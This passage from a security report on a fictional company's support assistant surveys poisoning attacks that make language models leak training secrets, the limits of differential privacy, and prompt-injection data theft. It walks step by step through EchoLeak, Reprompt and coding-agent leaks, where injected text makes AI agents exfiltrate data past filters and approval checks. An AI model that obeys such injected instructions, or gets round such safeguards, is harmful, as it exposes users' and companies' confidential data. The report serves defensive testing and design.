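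The same measurement helps property inference, because models trained on different mixes of data also differ in how much noise it takes to fool them. For this attack, an attacker normally trains many imitation ("shadow") models on different mixes and learns to tell them apart. With 100 shadow models, adding the noise measurement raised accuracy from 0.890 to 0.960, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it saved them from training at least 300 more. They tested the attack on only 100 target models, so the gain amounts to seven more models classified correctly. But accuracy rose in all nine combinations of network and dataset, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

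Correcting an attack's results afterwards helped least. If property inference indicates that most of the training pictures show animals, the attacker can slightly raise the membership score of any animal picture. But the attacker learns little about any one picture from a fact about the whole dataset, and some of the tests showed no clear improvement. Chaining three attacks also added little. Using adversarial examples to improve property inference, which then helped attribute inference, raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.901, because property inference was already reliable enough.

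These numbers do not apply to the support assistant. All the models classify images, and many were much more accurate on their training pictures than on new ones (0.896 against 0.677 for ResNet18 on CIFAR10), which makes the training pictures easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues also excluded model theft, because a stolen copy gives the attacker full access and so changes the conditions of the attack. They excluded attacks during training because they assume the attacker is not involved in training. That assumption fails for a company that fine-tunes on its customers' conversations, since any customer can write some of the training data.

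### Poisoning as a way to cause leaks

Poisoning is an attack on integrity, but an attacker can also use it to make a model reveal data that other people supplied, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022). According to *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), the attacker in *Truth Serum* makes membership inference more successful by adding mislabelled examples to the training set. *Privacy Backdoors* considers it a strong assumption that an attacker can do this, since developers tend to check their fine-tuning data and may remove such examples.

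Wen and colleagues therefore moved the poisoning to an earlier stage. Their attacker takes a freely available model, alters its weights and uploads it for others to use. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data that the attacker has never touched. The attacker then queries the finished model to learn whether particular records were in that data.

The attacker has to choose those records in advance. For language models that generate text, Wen and colleagues train the model to memorise the chosen records before they upload it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of any chosen record that is in the company's data, and the model partly forgets the rest. For image models, they instead make the model unusually bad at the chosen pictures, so any picture it later handles well was probably in the company's data.

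The main test on language models used GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal data. With one false alarm allowed per 100 non-members, membership inference identified 4.9 percent of the targeted records without poisoning and 87.4 percent with it. With poisoning, it identified 66.4 percent even of similar records that the attacker had not chosen. The poisoned model handled ordinary text as well as the clean one, so a company would have no obvious reason to suspect it. However, each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, and the gain might be smaller for a conversation that appears once.

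The gain also depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. With LoRA, poisoning raised the rate from 2.0 to 32.6 percent. With a version that also stores the weights at very low precision, poisoning raised it only from 1.6 to 4.9 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, as a simple precaution against modified copies.

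### Making a model memorise a secret

Membership inference is of limited use to attackers who don't already have the record. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) try to recover a secret, such as a Social Security number, when the attacker knows only the standard text around it.

The attack manipulates the model's loss, a number that measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to the model. For a secret s that follows the text x, the loss is −log P(s | x), so the model is more likely to generate the secret when the loss is low. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the secret number. The attacker adds records with the same surrounding text but random numbers in place of the secret, and arranges for training to raise the loss on those. The model can meet both training goals only by memorising the secret number exactly. A graph of the loss for similar numbers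 would show a narrow dip at the secret.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested attackers with three kinds of access. One can alter the training program, one can only contribute data, and one takes part in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. None of them sees the secret, and all of them use only ordinary queries once the model is in service. The attacker who can only contribute data cannot raise the loss directly, so they add text to each poisoned record that causes ordinary training to raise it. To find this text, the attacker needs a model with the same architecture as the company's.

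Al Mamun and colleagues tested nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100 secrets at a time. They measured the share of secrets that a model would generate with a probability above 0.5, which gives an attacker at least a 75 percent chance of seeing the secret in two tries. Without poisoning, the share was 0 or 1 percent. It rose to 99 or 100 percent when the attacker could alter the training program. When the attacker could only contribute data, it was 54 percent for the smallest model and 98 to 100 percent for the three Llama models, with the others in between. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the maximum for language models in this setting as 86 percent, which does not match their detailed results.

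In the federated tests, one malicious participant out of ten raised the share to between 83 and 100 percent. Al Mamun and colleagues tried four defences there. Two failed to exclude the attacker, a third excluded the attacker along with several honest participants, and the fourth removed only the attacker. In all three settings, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard reasoning tests, so those tests would not have revealed the attack.

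This method needs a lot of poisoned data. In a test with GPT-2 Small on one secret number, 100 poisoned records raised the model's probability of generating the number from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty records raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or 1,000 also worked less well than 100 because they raised the loss around the secret too much. An attacker using 100 records for each of 100 secrets would contribute 10,000 records. The Llama models had about 51,000 ordinary training examples, so roughly one record in six would be poisoned.

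In tests on three models that handle images as well as text, poisoning a smaller share of the data, about 5 percent, was enough to expose between 83 and 90 percent of the targeted numbers on medical forms.

An attacker who wants one customer's account number would need far fewer records, but would have to know which customer to target and how the number appears in the company's records. The company might also notice 100 messages that give different account numbers for the same person. And the models in these experiments went through the training data 20 times, which gave them many chances to memorise a secret.

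### Poisoning through ordinary conversations

Three months later, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) described an attack that needs less data and doesn't target a particular person. A company fine-tunes a model on examples from its users, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker knows roughly what the model is for but not which model the company started from, and after fine-tuning sees only the model's written answers. The attacker tries to recover as many of the other users' questions as possible.

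The attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers to the training data. For each question, the attacker adds a second exchange, in which the prompt asks for a question on a topic such as quadratic equations and the reply is the original question. Training on these pairs teaches the model to respond to a topic with a question from its training data, including questions that other people contributed. The attacker then asks the trained model for questions on many topics. To save queries, the attacker concentrates on topics where a separate, smaller model has trouble predicting the answers, since those answers are less likely to be generic.

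Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned records (about 2 percent of the total) to 5,040 ordinary ones. They used four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters and two datasets, OpenMathInstruct (mathematics problems) and AceReason (mathematics and programming problems). The table gives the percentage of other users' questions that they recovered almost word for word. The column for the original model gives the match rate without any fine-tuning on the data.

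| Dataset | Model | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poisoning | Fine-tuned, with poisoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1.84 | 6.48 | 4.64 |
| OpenMathInstruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 0.46 |
| OpenMathInstruct | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 2.38 | 8.44 | 6.06 |
| OpenMathInstruct | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46 | 1.85 | 4.47 | 2.62 |
| AceReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.09 |
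| AceReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.90 | 6.07 | 4.17 |
| AceReason | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.59 | 0.75 |
| AceReason | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.26 | 1.21 | 5.53 | 4.32 |

Poisoning increased extraction in all eight rows, but by very different amounts. In each row it also recovered more than an existing attack in which a dishonest supplier plants a backdoor in the model before the company fine-tunes it. Furukawa and Oprea emphasise a 3.71-fold increase for Qwen2.5-14B with only 50 poisoned records. However, the same number of records lowered extraction from Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason from 1.19 to 0.84 percent. On a third dataset, which mixes general and financial questions, 100 poisoned records lowered extraction for both Qwen models. The questions in that dataset are short, and the original models already produced similar ones, so it is harder to tell which matches were memorised.

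The number of queries had a larger effect than the poisoning. Making ten times as many queries raised the share of questions recovered from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 6.48 to 19.31 percent on OpenMathInstruct. A tester who queried the poisoned model more often than the clean one would wrongly attribute much of that increase to the poisoning.

Collecting more conversations to dilute one user's contributions may not protect a company. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned records at 100 and increased the ordinary data from 2,500 to 10,000 records. The poisoned share fell from about 4 percent to 1 percent, but extraction from Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 6.48 and 7.51 percent. Capping the number of conversations from each user would make more sense than capping their share, although an attacker could open several accounts.

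The version of the attack most relevant to the support assistant is one in which the attacker only chats with the company's model. The attacker writes the messages, the model writes the replies, and the company later trains on both. This version also increased extraction in all eight cases, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The attacker in the main experiment had an advantage because the poisoned questions came from the same dataset as the other users' questions. The recovered text consisted of mathematics and programming problems, so neither version shows how readily a model would reveal customers' names or complaints.

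Filtering the data did little to stop the attack. The best of four filters, set to flag 2 percent of the records, caught 39 percent of the poisoned ones, and most of the records it flagged were harmless. The poisoned exchanges are hard to find because they are well written and on topic. Training the model only on the replies, not on the users' messages, helped more. That reduced word-for-word recovery of the messages in all four cases that Furukawa and Oprea tested, but poisoning still slightly increased recovery in three of them.

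### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a trained model. Take any two training sets that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. Training is differentially private if

P(the first training set gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the second gives a result in S) + δ

When ε is small, an attacker can hardly tell from the model whether the record was in the training data. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Developers usually provide this protection with DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on every training step and then adds random noise.

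The definition covers every possible training set, including one that an attacker has poisoned. If the company runs the private training correctly, poisoning can therefore bring the leak closer to the limit but not past it. The protection in practice depends on how much leakage the limit allows.

How much protection differential privacy gives at a particular ε depends on what the attacker wants to know. If ε is 10 and δ is small enough to ignore, the factor e^ε is about 22,000. Someone guessing a random nine-digit number that appears in one record has a one-in-a-billion chance without the model and at most about a one-in-45,000 chance with it. In membership inference, the attacker starts with even odds, and the highest possible accuracy is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 99.995 percent when ε is 10 and 73 percent when ε is 1. An ε of 10 can thus protect an account number quite well and offer almost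 no guarantee against membership inference.

Liu and colleagues report that combined attacks can partly bypass differential privacy, but their results are well within these limits. They trained models with ε at 10, 20 and 50. In one test on CIFAR10, membership inference alone reached an accuracy of 0.529, and adversarial examples raised it to 0.659. Differential privacy did not stop property inference, which is unsurprising because the share of animals in a dataset is not a fact about any one record. Combining attacks sometimes made them less accurate on these models. With ε at 10, adversarial examples lowered the accuracy of property inference on CIFAR10 from 0.890 to 0.610. At that setting, differential privacy also lowered ResNet18's own accuracy on new CIFAR10 pictures from 68 percent to 33 percent.

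Al Mamun and colleagues make a bolder claim. They found that DP-SGD stopped their poisoned model from generating the secret, but they then looked for it in another way. The attacker draws up a list of candidate numbers and asks for the model's loss on each one, as well as on slightly altered versions of it. Each candidate gets a score:

Score = (average loss on the altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

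A memorised number should have a much lower loss than its neighbours and therefore a high score. The method ranks the secret among other candidates, like the exposure measure that testers use with canaries, so the model does not have to produce the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that the method recovers secrets despite differential privacy. The table shows their results for one number in a poisoned GPT-2 Small. A lower validation loss means a better model, and the last column shows how many standard deviations the secret's score is above or below the average score of the wrong candidates.

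| ε | Validation loss | Rank of the secret | Score relative to wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 | −0.59 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 | 1.37 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | First | 2.92 |
| Infinite | 0.71 | First | 17.62 |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, which sets no limit on the leak. Those models were trained with some noise but had no privacy guarantee for an attacker to get past. Values of 100 and 500 are hardly better, since the limit grows with e^ε and e^100 has 44 digits. At ε = 10, the secret scored below the average wrong candidate but still made the top 100, which suggests that the list of candidates was short. Al Mamun and colleagues do not give its length. They report that the secret never reached the top 100 in unpoisoned models but give no scores for those models, so it is hard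 to tell how much the poisoning contributed.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that protection makes a model less useful. The model with ε = 10 was far worse at predicting text than the one with almost no noise, and a company might not want to use it. But the experiment tested only one small model and one secret, and the attacker could alter the training program. Someone with that much control could presumably turn the noise off.

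As the experiment shows, a company that switches on DP-SGD with very little noise could easily assume that its data are safe because the model no longer generates any planted secrets. To check, testers should calculate ε and also try ranking candidates by their loss. The support assistant returns only text, so an outsider could not use this ranking unless another interface exposed the model's probabilities.

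The company also needs to decide what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record, a customer who has contacted support 20 times has 20 records. In the worst case the limits add up, so an ε of 1 for each conversation becomes an ε of 20 for that customer.

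## How prompt injection leads to data theft

Attackers usually use prompt injection to steal documents that an assistant can open while it works. Poisoning, by contrast, recovers data that a model has memorised. Prompt injection does not require tampering with the model's training, and differential privacy does not protect against it, because the model only has to read the document and pass it on.

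Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection attacks have come to resemble malware. They call the hostile text "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages, adapting the kill chain that security analysts use for conventional break-ins. They also think the usual comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection usually harms one database, while prompt injection can misuse anything the application can read, change or send.

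### Seven stages, from an email to a stolen contract

Initial access puts the attacker's text into the model's input. In the support assistant, this happens when the program opens the false billing complaint. This step violates no security goal yet, since anyone may write to the company. Integrity fails when the model treats the text as instructions.

In this stage, which breaks integrity, the attacker jailbreaks the model. Brodt and colleagues call this privilege escalation, a term that normally means moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. A language model has no administrator's account, but its developers train it to withhold some of its abilities, and a system prompt forbids the use of others. The support assistant, for example, can email a contract to an outside address even if its system prompt tells it not to. An attacker who gets it to ignore that rule gains the use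 of an ability it already had, much as an intruder with administrator's rights can use functions the computer already had.

Injection and jailbreaking often appear together because injection delivers the text, and a jailbreak helps if the model would otherwise refuse the request. The attacker can leave out the jailbreak if the request looks like part of the assistant's normal work. The comparison with administrator's rights is imperfect because those rights usually last until someone removes them, while a model may agree to a request once and refuse it a minute later.

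*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes the two attacks differently. It defines a jailbreak as defeating the model's own safety training, and an injection as overriding the instructions of an application or its user. Making the assistant email a contract against its system prompt would then be an injection but not a jailbreak. Anyone comparing jailbreak figures from different tests should check which definition the testers used.

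The third stage is reconnaissance, which comes before entry in an ordinary break-in but after it here. The injected text contains instructions for the model to find out which files, tools and stored records it can reach and to choose the next step accordingly. If the findings go back to the attacker, confidentiality is breached. An attacker who already knows the product can skip this stage.

Injected instructions can stay in the system after the first conversation ends. A hostile email may remain in the mailbox, where the search finds it again whenever someone asks a related question. An instruction in the assistant's long-term memory is more reliable for the attacker, because the application loads it into every conversation. In both cases, the attacker has damaged the integrity of stored data.

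Command and control lets the attacker change the injected instructions later. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant a note in ChatGPT's memory telling it to keep checking another page for new instructions. Command and control requires persistence and an application that can read from the internet. It extends the loss of integrity because the attacker can give the system a different task each day.

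In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other programs or people, compromising the integrity of systems that the attacker never contacted directly. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made an email assistant copy the hostile text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the victim.

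In the final stage, called "actions on objective", the contract leaves the company, which breaches confidentiality. Other attackers might delete records, which harms integrity and availability, or take money. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency on the 482nd attempt.

Attackers can skip, merge or overlap many of these stages. For a tester, the final stage is the main attack and the earlier ones are possible support attacks.

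### Longer chains in 36 published cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many cases included each stage.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 |
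| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Average number of stages | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Of the 36 attacks, 22 had four or more stages, and none had more than five. Brodt and colleagues write "at least twenty-one" in their abstract, which is one too few, and "at least fifteen" in their introduction, which fits only the cases from 2025 onwards. Data theft was the most common outcome, occurring in 20 of the 36 attacks.

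Most of the increase in the number of stages per attack came between 2023 and 2024, and the average has hardly risen since, although Brodt and colleagues describe the increase as steady. Only three of the cases are from 2023. Persistence and lateral movement became more common after 2024, but applications had also changed, and an attacker can plant an instruction in a chatbot's memory only if the chatbot has one.

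The counting method also makes some chains look longer than they are. In several cases no jailbreak took place, and what is counted as privilege escalation is a feature of the application, such as a search that mixes outside emails with internal files. An email that stays in a mailbox until a search finds it counts as persistence. By these rules, almost any theft that starts with an email to an assistant with this kind of search has four stages.

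A company cannot use this sample to estimate how often attackers try to steal data through an assistant like its own, or how often they succeed. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, and people rarely publish reports of failed injections.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections on the web rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. In two public contests, only about 2 percent of the distinct attack texts achieved their goal. Contestants submit many experiments that a real attacker might never send, so this figure is not a base rate either, but it suggests that failed attacks far outnumber the successes that get published.

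### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a useful case to follow from start to finish because the attacker had to get past several defences. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and company files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public documents, without having reproduced it:

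1. The attacker, who has no account at the company, sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, but the attacker worded them as a normal request to the human reader, and the classifier let them through. No security goal has failed yet.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows the instructions. This breaks integrity. Confidentiality still holds, because the employee has a right to see those files.
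3. Copilot writes sensitive details into a web address that belongs to the attacker and includes the address in its answer as a link. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. If the employee clicked the link, the details would reach the attacker.
4. To avoid relying on a click, the attacker has Copilot present the address as an image, since the application loads images automatically. However, the application refuses to load images from unapproved sites.
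5. One approved site belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch outside addresses on request. The attacker routes the image through it, and the details leave the company. This breaks confidentiality.

The support attacks in this chain serve different purposes. The image removes the need for a click, and the Teams service gets around the block that would otherwise stop the theft. A tester who tried the image alone would have seen the block work and might have recorded a pass.

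EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything from the attacker, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the attacker's email. The attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most a broken image. Someone testing for such a leak therefore cannot rely on reading Copilot's answers.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system, but Brodt and colleagues list several earlier demonstrations against commercial products, including Bing Chat in June 2023 and Slack's assistant in August 2024.

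Copilot could not send email on its own, which may be the most useful detail for the company with the support assistant. Removing that assistant's mail tool would not necessarily prevent a leak if staff read its answers in a program that loads images.

### Reprompt and control after one click

EchoLeak's instructions were fixed when the attacker sent the email. In January 2026, the security company Varonis published *Reprompt* (2026), which describes an attack that let the attacker keep giving new instructions to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own website.

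The Hacker News describes three techniques used in an attack on Copilot. First, a link contained a message that Copilot treated as if the user had typed it. Second, Copilot's safeguard against sending data out applied only to the first request, so the attacker got around it by having Copilot do everything twice. Third, the message told Copilot to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new question on the previous answers. This exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat.

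Integrity failed as soon as Copilot accepted the attacker's message as the user's. Confidentiality failed again with each answer that went to the server. The opening message did not reveal what the attacker would ask for later, so it could not show a filter what was at risk or an investigator what had been taken. Testers should therefore check whether a safeguard still works on the second and tenth request.

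Reprompt is one of only two cases in which Brodt and colleagues found command and control. The control lasted for one session, whereas ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT from the same month, could store its instructions in the assistant's memory. Brodt and colleagues list Reprompt among attacks on enterprise tools, but The Hacker News reports that it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026.

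### Safe decisions that add up to a leak

Both attacks on Copilot exploited gaps in defences, but data can also leak when each decision looks reasonable by itself. In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described such leaks in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, the software that turns the model's output into commands and decides which ones to allow. Meged attacked the agents in their default configurations, on the vendors' own software projects.

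Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a typical sequence. An outsider proposes a change to a public software project and includes a bug report. The agent reads the report and takes commands from it, which the harness approves because they look safe. The agent then posts the results in the project's discussion thread, where it normally reports.

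Both decisions seem reasonable, since a command that only reads a file does no damage and maintainers want to see the agent's results. But if the file contains an access key, the agent publishes the key when it posts the output. The attack violates integrity when an outsider's text determines what the agent reads, and confidentiality when the agent posts the output. The support assistant's permissions to look up contracts and answer emails combine in the same way.

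The flaws differed between vendors. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets. The company fixed each flaw that Meged reported, but he used each fix to find the new boundary and looked for the next flaw there. His final method made no connection to an attacker's server, wrote no files and left no logs. When it ran a command, Google's harness failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. That finding was part of a security advisory with the maximum severity score of 10. With OpenAI's agent, one stage of a job could leave behind material that the next stage trusted.

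News reports differ on what Meged stole. Help Net Security mentions stolen secrets only for Anthropic, while *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged took secrets from all three vendors' projects. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists credential theft as a risk for both Anthropic's and Google's agents. It adds that all three vendors have released mitigations, though organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

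Meged recommends checking data again when a program uses it, because an earlier approval may no longer make sense then. For example, a command that is harmless while its output stays on one computer may be harmful if the output goes to a public page. Testers can apply this by tracing every path that carries the agent's output to a later stage with different permissions, since these agents would have passed a test of the approval rule alone.

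Even a security review can expose an agent to this kind of attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how instructions scattered through a software library's source code made Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run an attacker's code while checking the library for flaws. The attack worked with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes where the agent does not ask a person to approve each step. The demonstration showed only code execution, but an attacker who can run code on a developer's computer could use that access as a support attack for theft.

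### Injection combined with older web flaws

Some attacks use a language model to exploit an ordinary website flaw. In cross-site scripting, a website displays an attacker's text without disabling any code in it, and the visitor's browser runs the code as if it came from the site. Developers usually guard against this by cleaning what users type, but they may forget to do the same for a model's output.

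Rehberger found such a flaw in DeepSeek's chat website in November 2024. He gave the chatbot encoded text and asked it to return only the decoded version, which contained a small program. The website ran the program when it displayed the answer. The program could then read the token that kept the user logged in, which an attacker could have used to take over the account. Running foreign code in the page was an integrity failure, and it led to a confidentiality failure when the code read the token.

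McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) argue in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that such hybrid attacks get past both conventional web defences and defences made for AI. The three researchers work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences against prompt injection, and they acknowledge that few studies measure how often hybrid attacks succeed outside the laboratory. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) makes the more restrained argument that the model usually carries the attacker's input to a flaw that was already there. This fits the DeepSeek case better, because the standard remedy, disabling code in text before displaying it, would have stopped the attack if the developers had applied it to the model's answers.

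Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight combinations, five from published cases and three they constructed by analogy. One of the published cases closely resembles the support assistant. A shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking, so anyone who supplied a valid number could get that customer's email address and shipping details. The numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern, and the shop did not limit attempts. The attacker hardly needed an injection, because the main weakness was the missing permission check.

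In one of the constructed cases, the support attack uses a web flaw called cross-site request forgery. A malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to an AI assistant the victim is logged in to. The request writes a false payment address into the assistant's memory. Nothing visible happens until the victim asks how to pay a bill, perhaps weeks later.

They also tested a constructed case of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address that only the server can reach. Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts and has a tool that fetches web addresses. The same computer runs an administration page that TicketOracle can open but outsiders cannot. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded with each of seven models in April 2026. The attacker typed the request into the chat in the first four columns and planted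 it in a concert review in the last two.

| Model | Find an open port | Read user records | Make a change | Make a change with no visible reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
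| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally insecure in every row of the first five columns, so the choice of model made a large difference. Reading user records breaks confidentiality, and deleting a user breaks integrity. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-oss did worse on visible changes than on reading records, so a test for leaks alone would have underestimated the danger from both.

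The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Even if the ten attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But all ten took place in one conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave shorter and firmer refusals as the requests went on, which suggests that the earlier attempts affected the later ones.

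The stricter system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The program did not enforce this list. The prompt stopped every direct attack, but Llama still obeyed the planted review. The review's successes against Llama rose from six to ten, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had also adapted its text to get around the new rules, so the rise does not show that stricter instructions made Llama less safe. They recommend letting the model choose a concert while the application builds the address. The attacker can then influence the choice of concert but cannot send the server to any other address.

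### The three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named three conditions for data theft through a language model. As Brodt and colleagues summarise them, the application must take in untrusted text, have access to sensitive data, and be able to communicate with the outside world. All three conditions were present in each of the attacks on Copilot and the coding agents.

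| Case | Untrusted text | Sensitive data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from a stranger | Employee's messages and files | Image loaded through Teams |
| Reprompt | Message inside a link | Victim's files and personal details | Exchange with the attacker's server |
| Coding agent | Bug report | Access keys | Public discussion thread |
| Support assistant | Customer email | Contracts | Reply or new email |

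Removing any one condition would prevent the theft. The company cannot remove the first, because the support assistant has to read emails from strangers. Stopping data from leaving is difficult. Allowing the assistant to reply only to the sender would not prevent the contract theft, because the sender is the attacker. The company would also have to find and block less obvious routes, such as images.

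The remaining option is to restrict access to the sensitive data. The program that handles incoming emails could use an account that reads only public help pages, and customers with questions about their contracts would have to sign in. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Some customers would find the extra step annoying, but even a convincing email with injected instructions could no longer retrieve a contract.

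Least privilege is harder to apply to Copilot, whose purpose is to search everything an employee can see. Reddy and Gujral suggest limiting it to internal sources unless the employee explicitly asks for outside material. They claim that EchoLeak would then fail, but their chart of defences marks the measure as unable to stop the final theft. The chart is theoretical, since they ran no tests. The measure would probably have kept the hostile email out of most answers, but not when an employee asked for a summary of that day's mail.

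Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to delete a customer's records doesn't need access to sensitive data or a way to send data out, as the TicketOracle test showed. A company that removes one condition should still test for attacks on integrity and availability.

Brodt and colleagues also reviewed defences for each stage of the chain. They found many against the first two stages, but only three against command and control, three against lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. They judged that defences strong enough to prevent an attack altogether also make an application significantly less useful, but they based this on published designs and did not measure it.

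### Separating instructions from data

A common defence marks outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Developers can also train a model to give such text less authority. Both measures help, but they depend on the model's behaviour, and attackers who adapt to a defence can often defeat it. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in practice, solve it.

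CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps any model that has read untrusted text from deciding what to do. One model sees only the trusted user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads emails and other outside text and extracts the information that the program needs, but it cannot use tools or change the program. Ordinary software runs the program and checks before each action whether the data may go where the action would send it.

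Suppose an employee asks such an assistant to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. The plan has two steps. If the email also contains an instruction to send the employee's files to a stranger, that instruction may fool the second model. But the plan has no step for sending files, so at worst the assistant adds the wrong date to the calendar.

According to McHugh and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a figure that does not include the cost of building the system. Brodt and colleagues rate designs of this type as difficult to deploy and restrictive in long conversations, where the right plan may depend on the contents of an email the agent has not yet read.

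CaMeL also needs instructions from a trusted person, which is a problem for the support assistant because the person making the request may be the attacker. The company's developers would have to write the plans in advance. For a billing question, the plan might be to identify the customer through a login, retrieve that customer's invoices and draft a reply. An email could supply an invoice number but could not add a search for someone else's contract.

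Some attacks would remain possible. McHugh and colleagues note that CaMeL still has side channels, or indirect ways for information to escape. Damianakis and Psounis point out that such designs make guarantees about the flow of actions and data, but the model is as easily confused as before. A hostile email could still make the assistant misstate a refund rule or give a member of staff a false summary of a complaint, and that person could act on the summary without any software check having failed.

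## Jailbreaking and the extraction of memorised text

Permission checks can stop the support assistant from fetching another customer's contract, but they don't cover what the model learned in training. If the model memorised a complaint during fine-tuning, that complaint is in the weights, and no software checks who is asking before the model generates it. The main protection is the model's training to refuse such requests, perhaps with a filter on its answers. An attacker can therefore use a jailbreak as the support attack, to get past the refusal, and extraction as the main attack.

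### Why models memorise

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes extraction from memorisation. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights hold that text in some form. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed extraction does not show that the text is absent from the weights.

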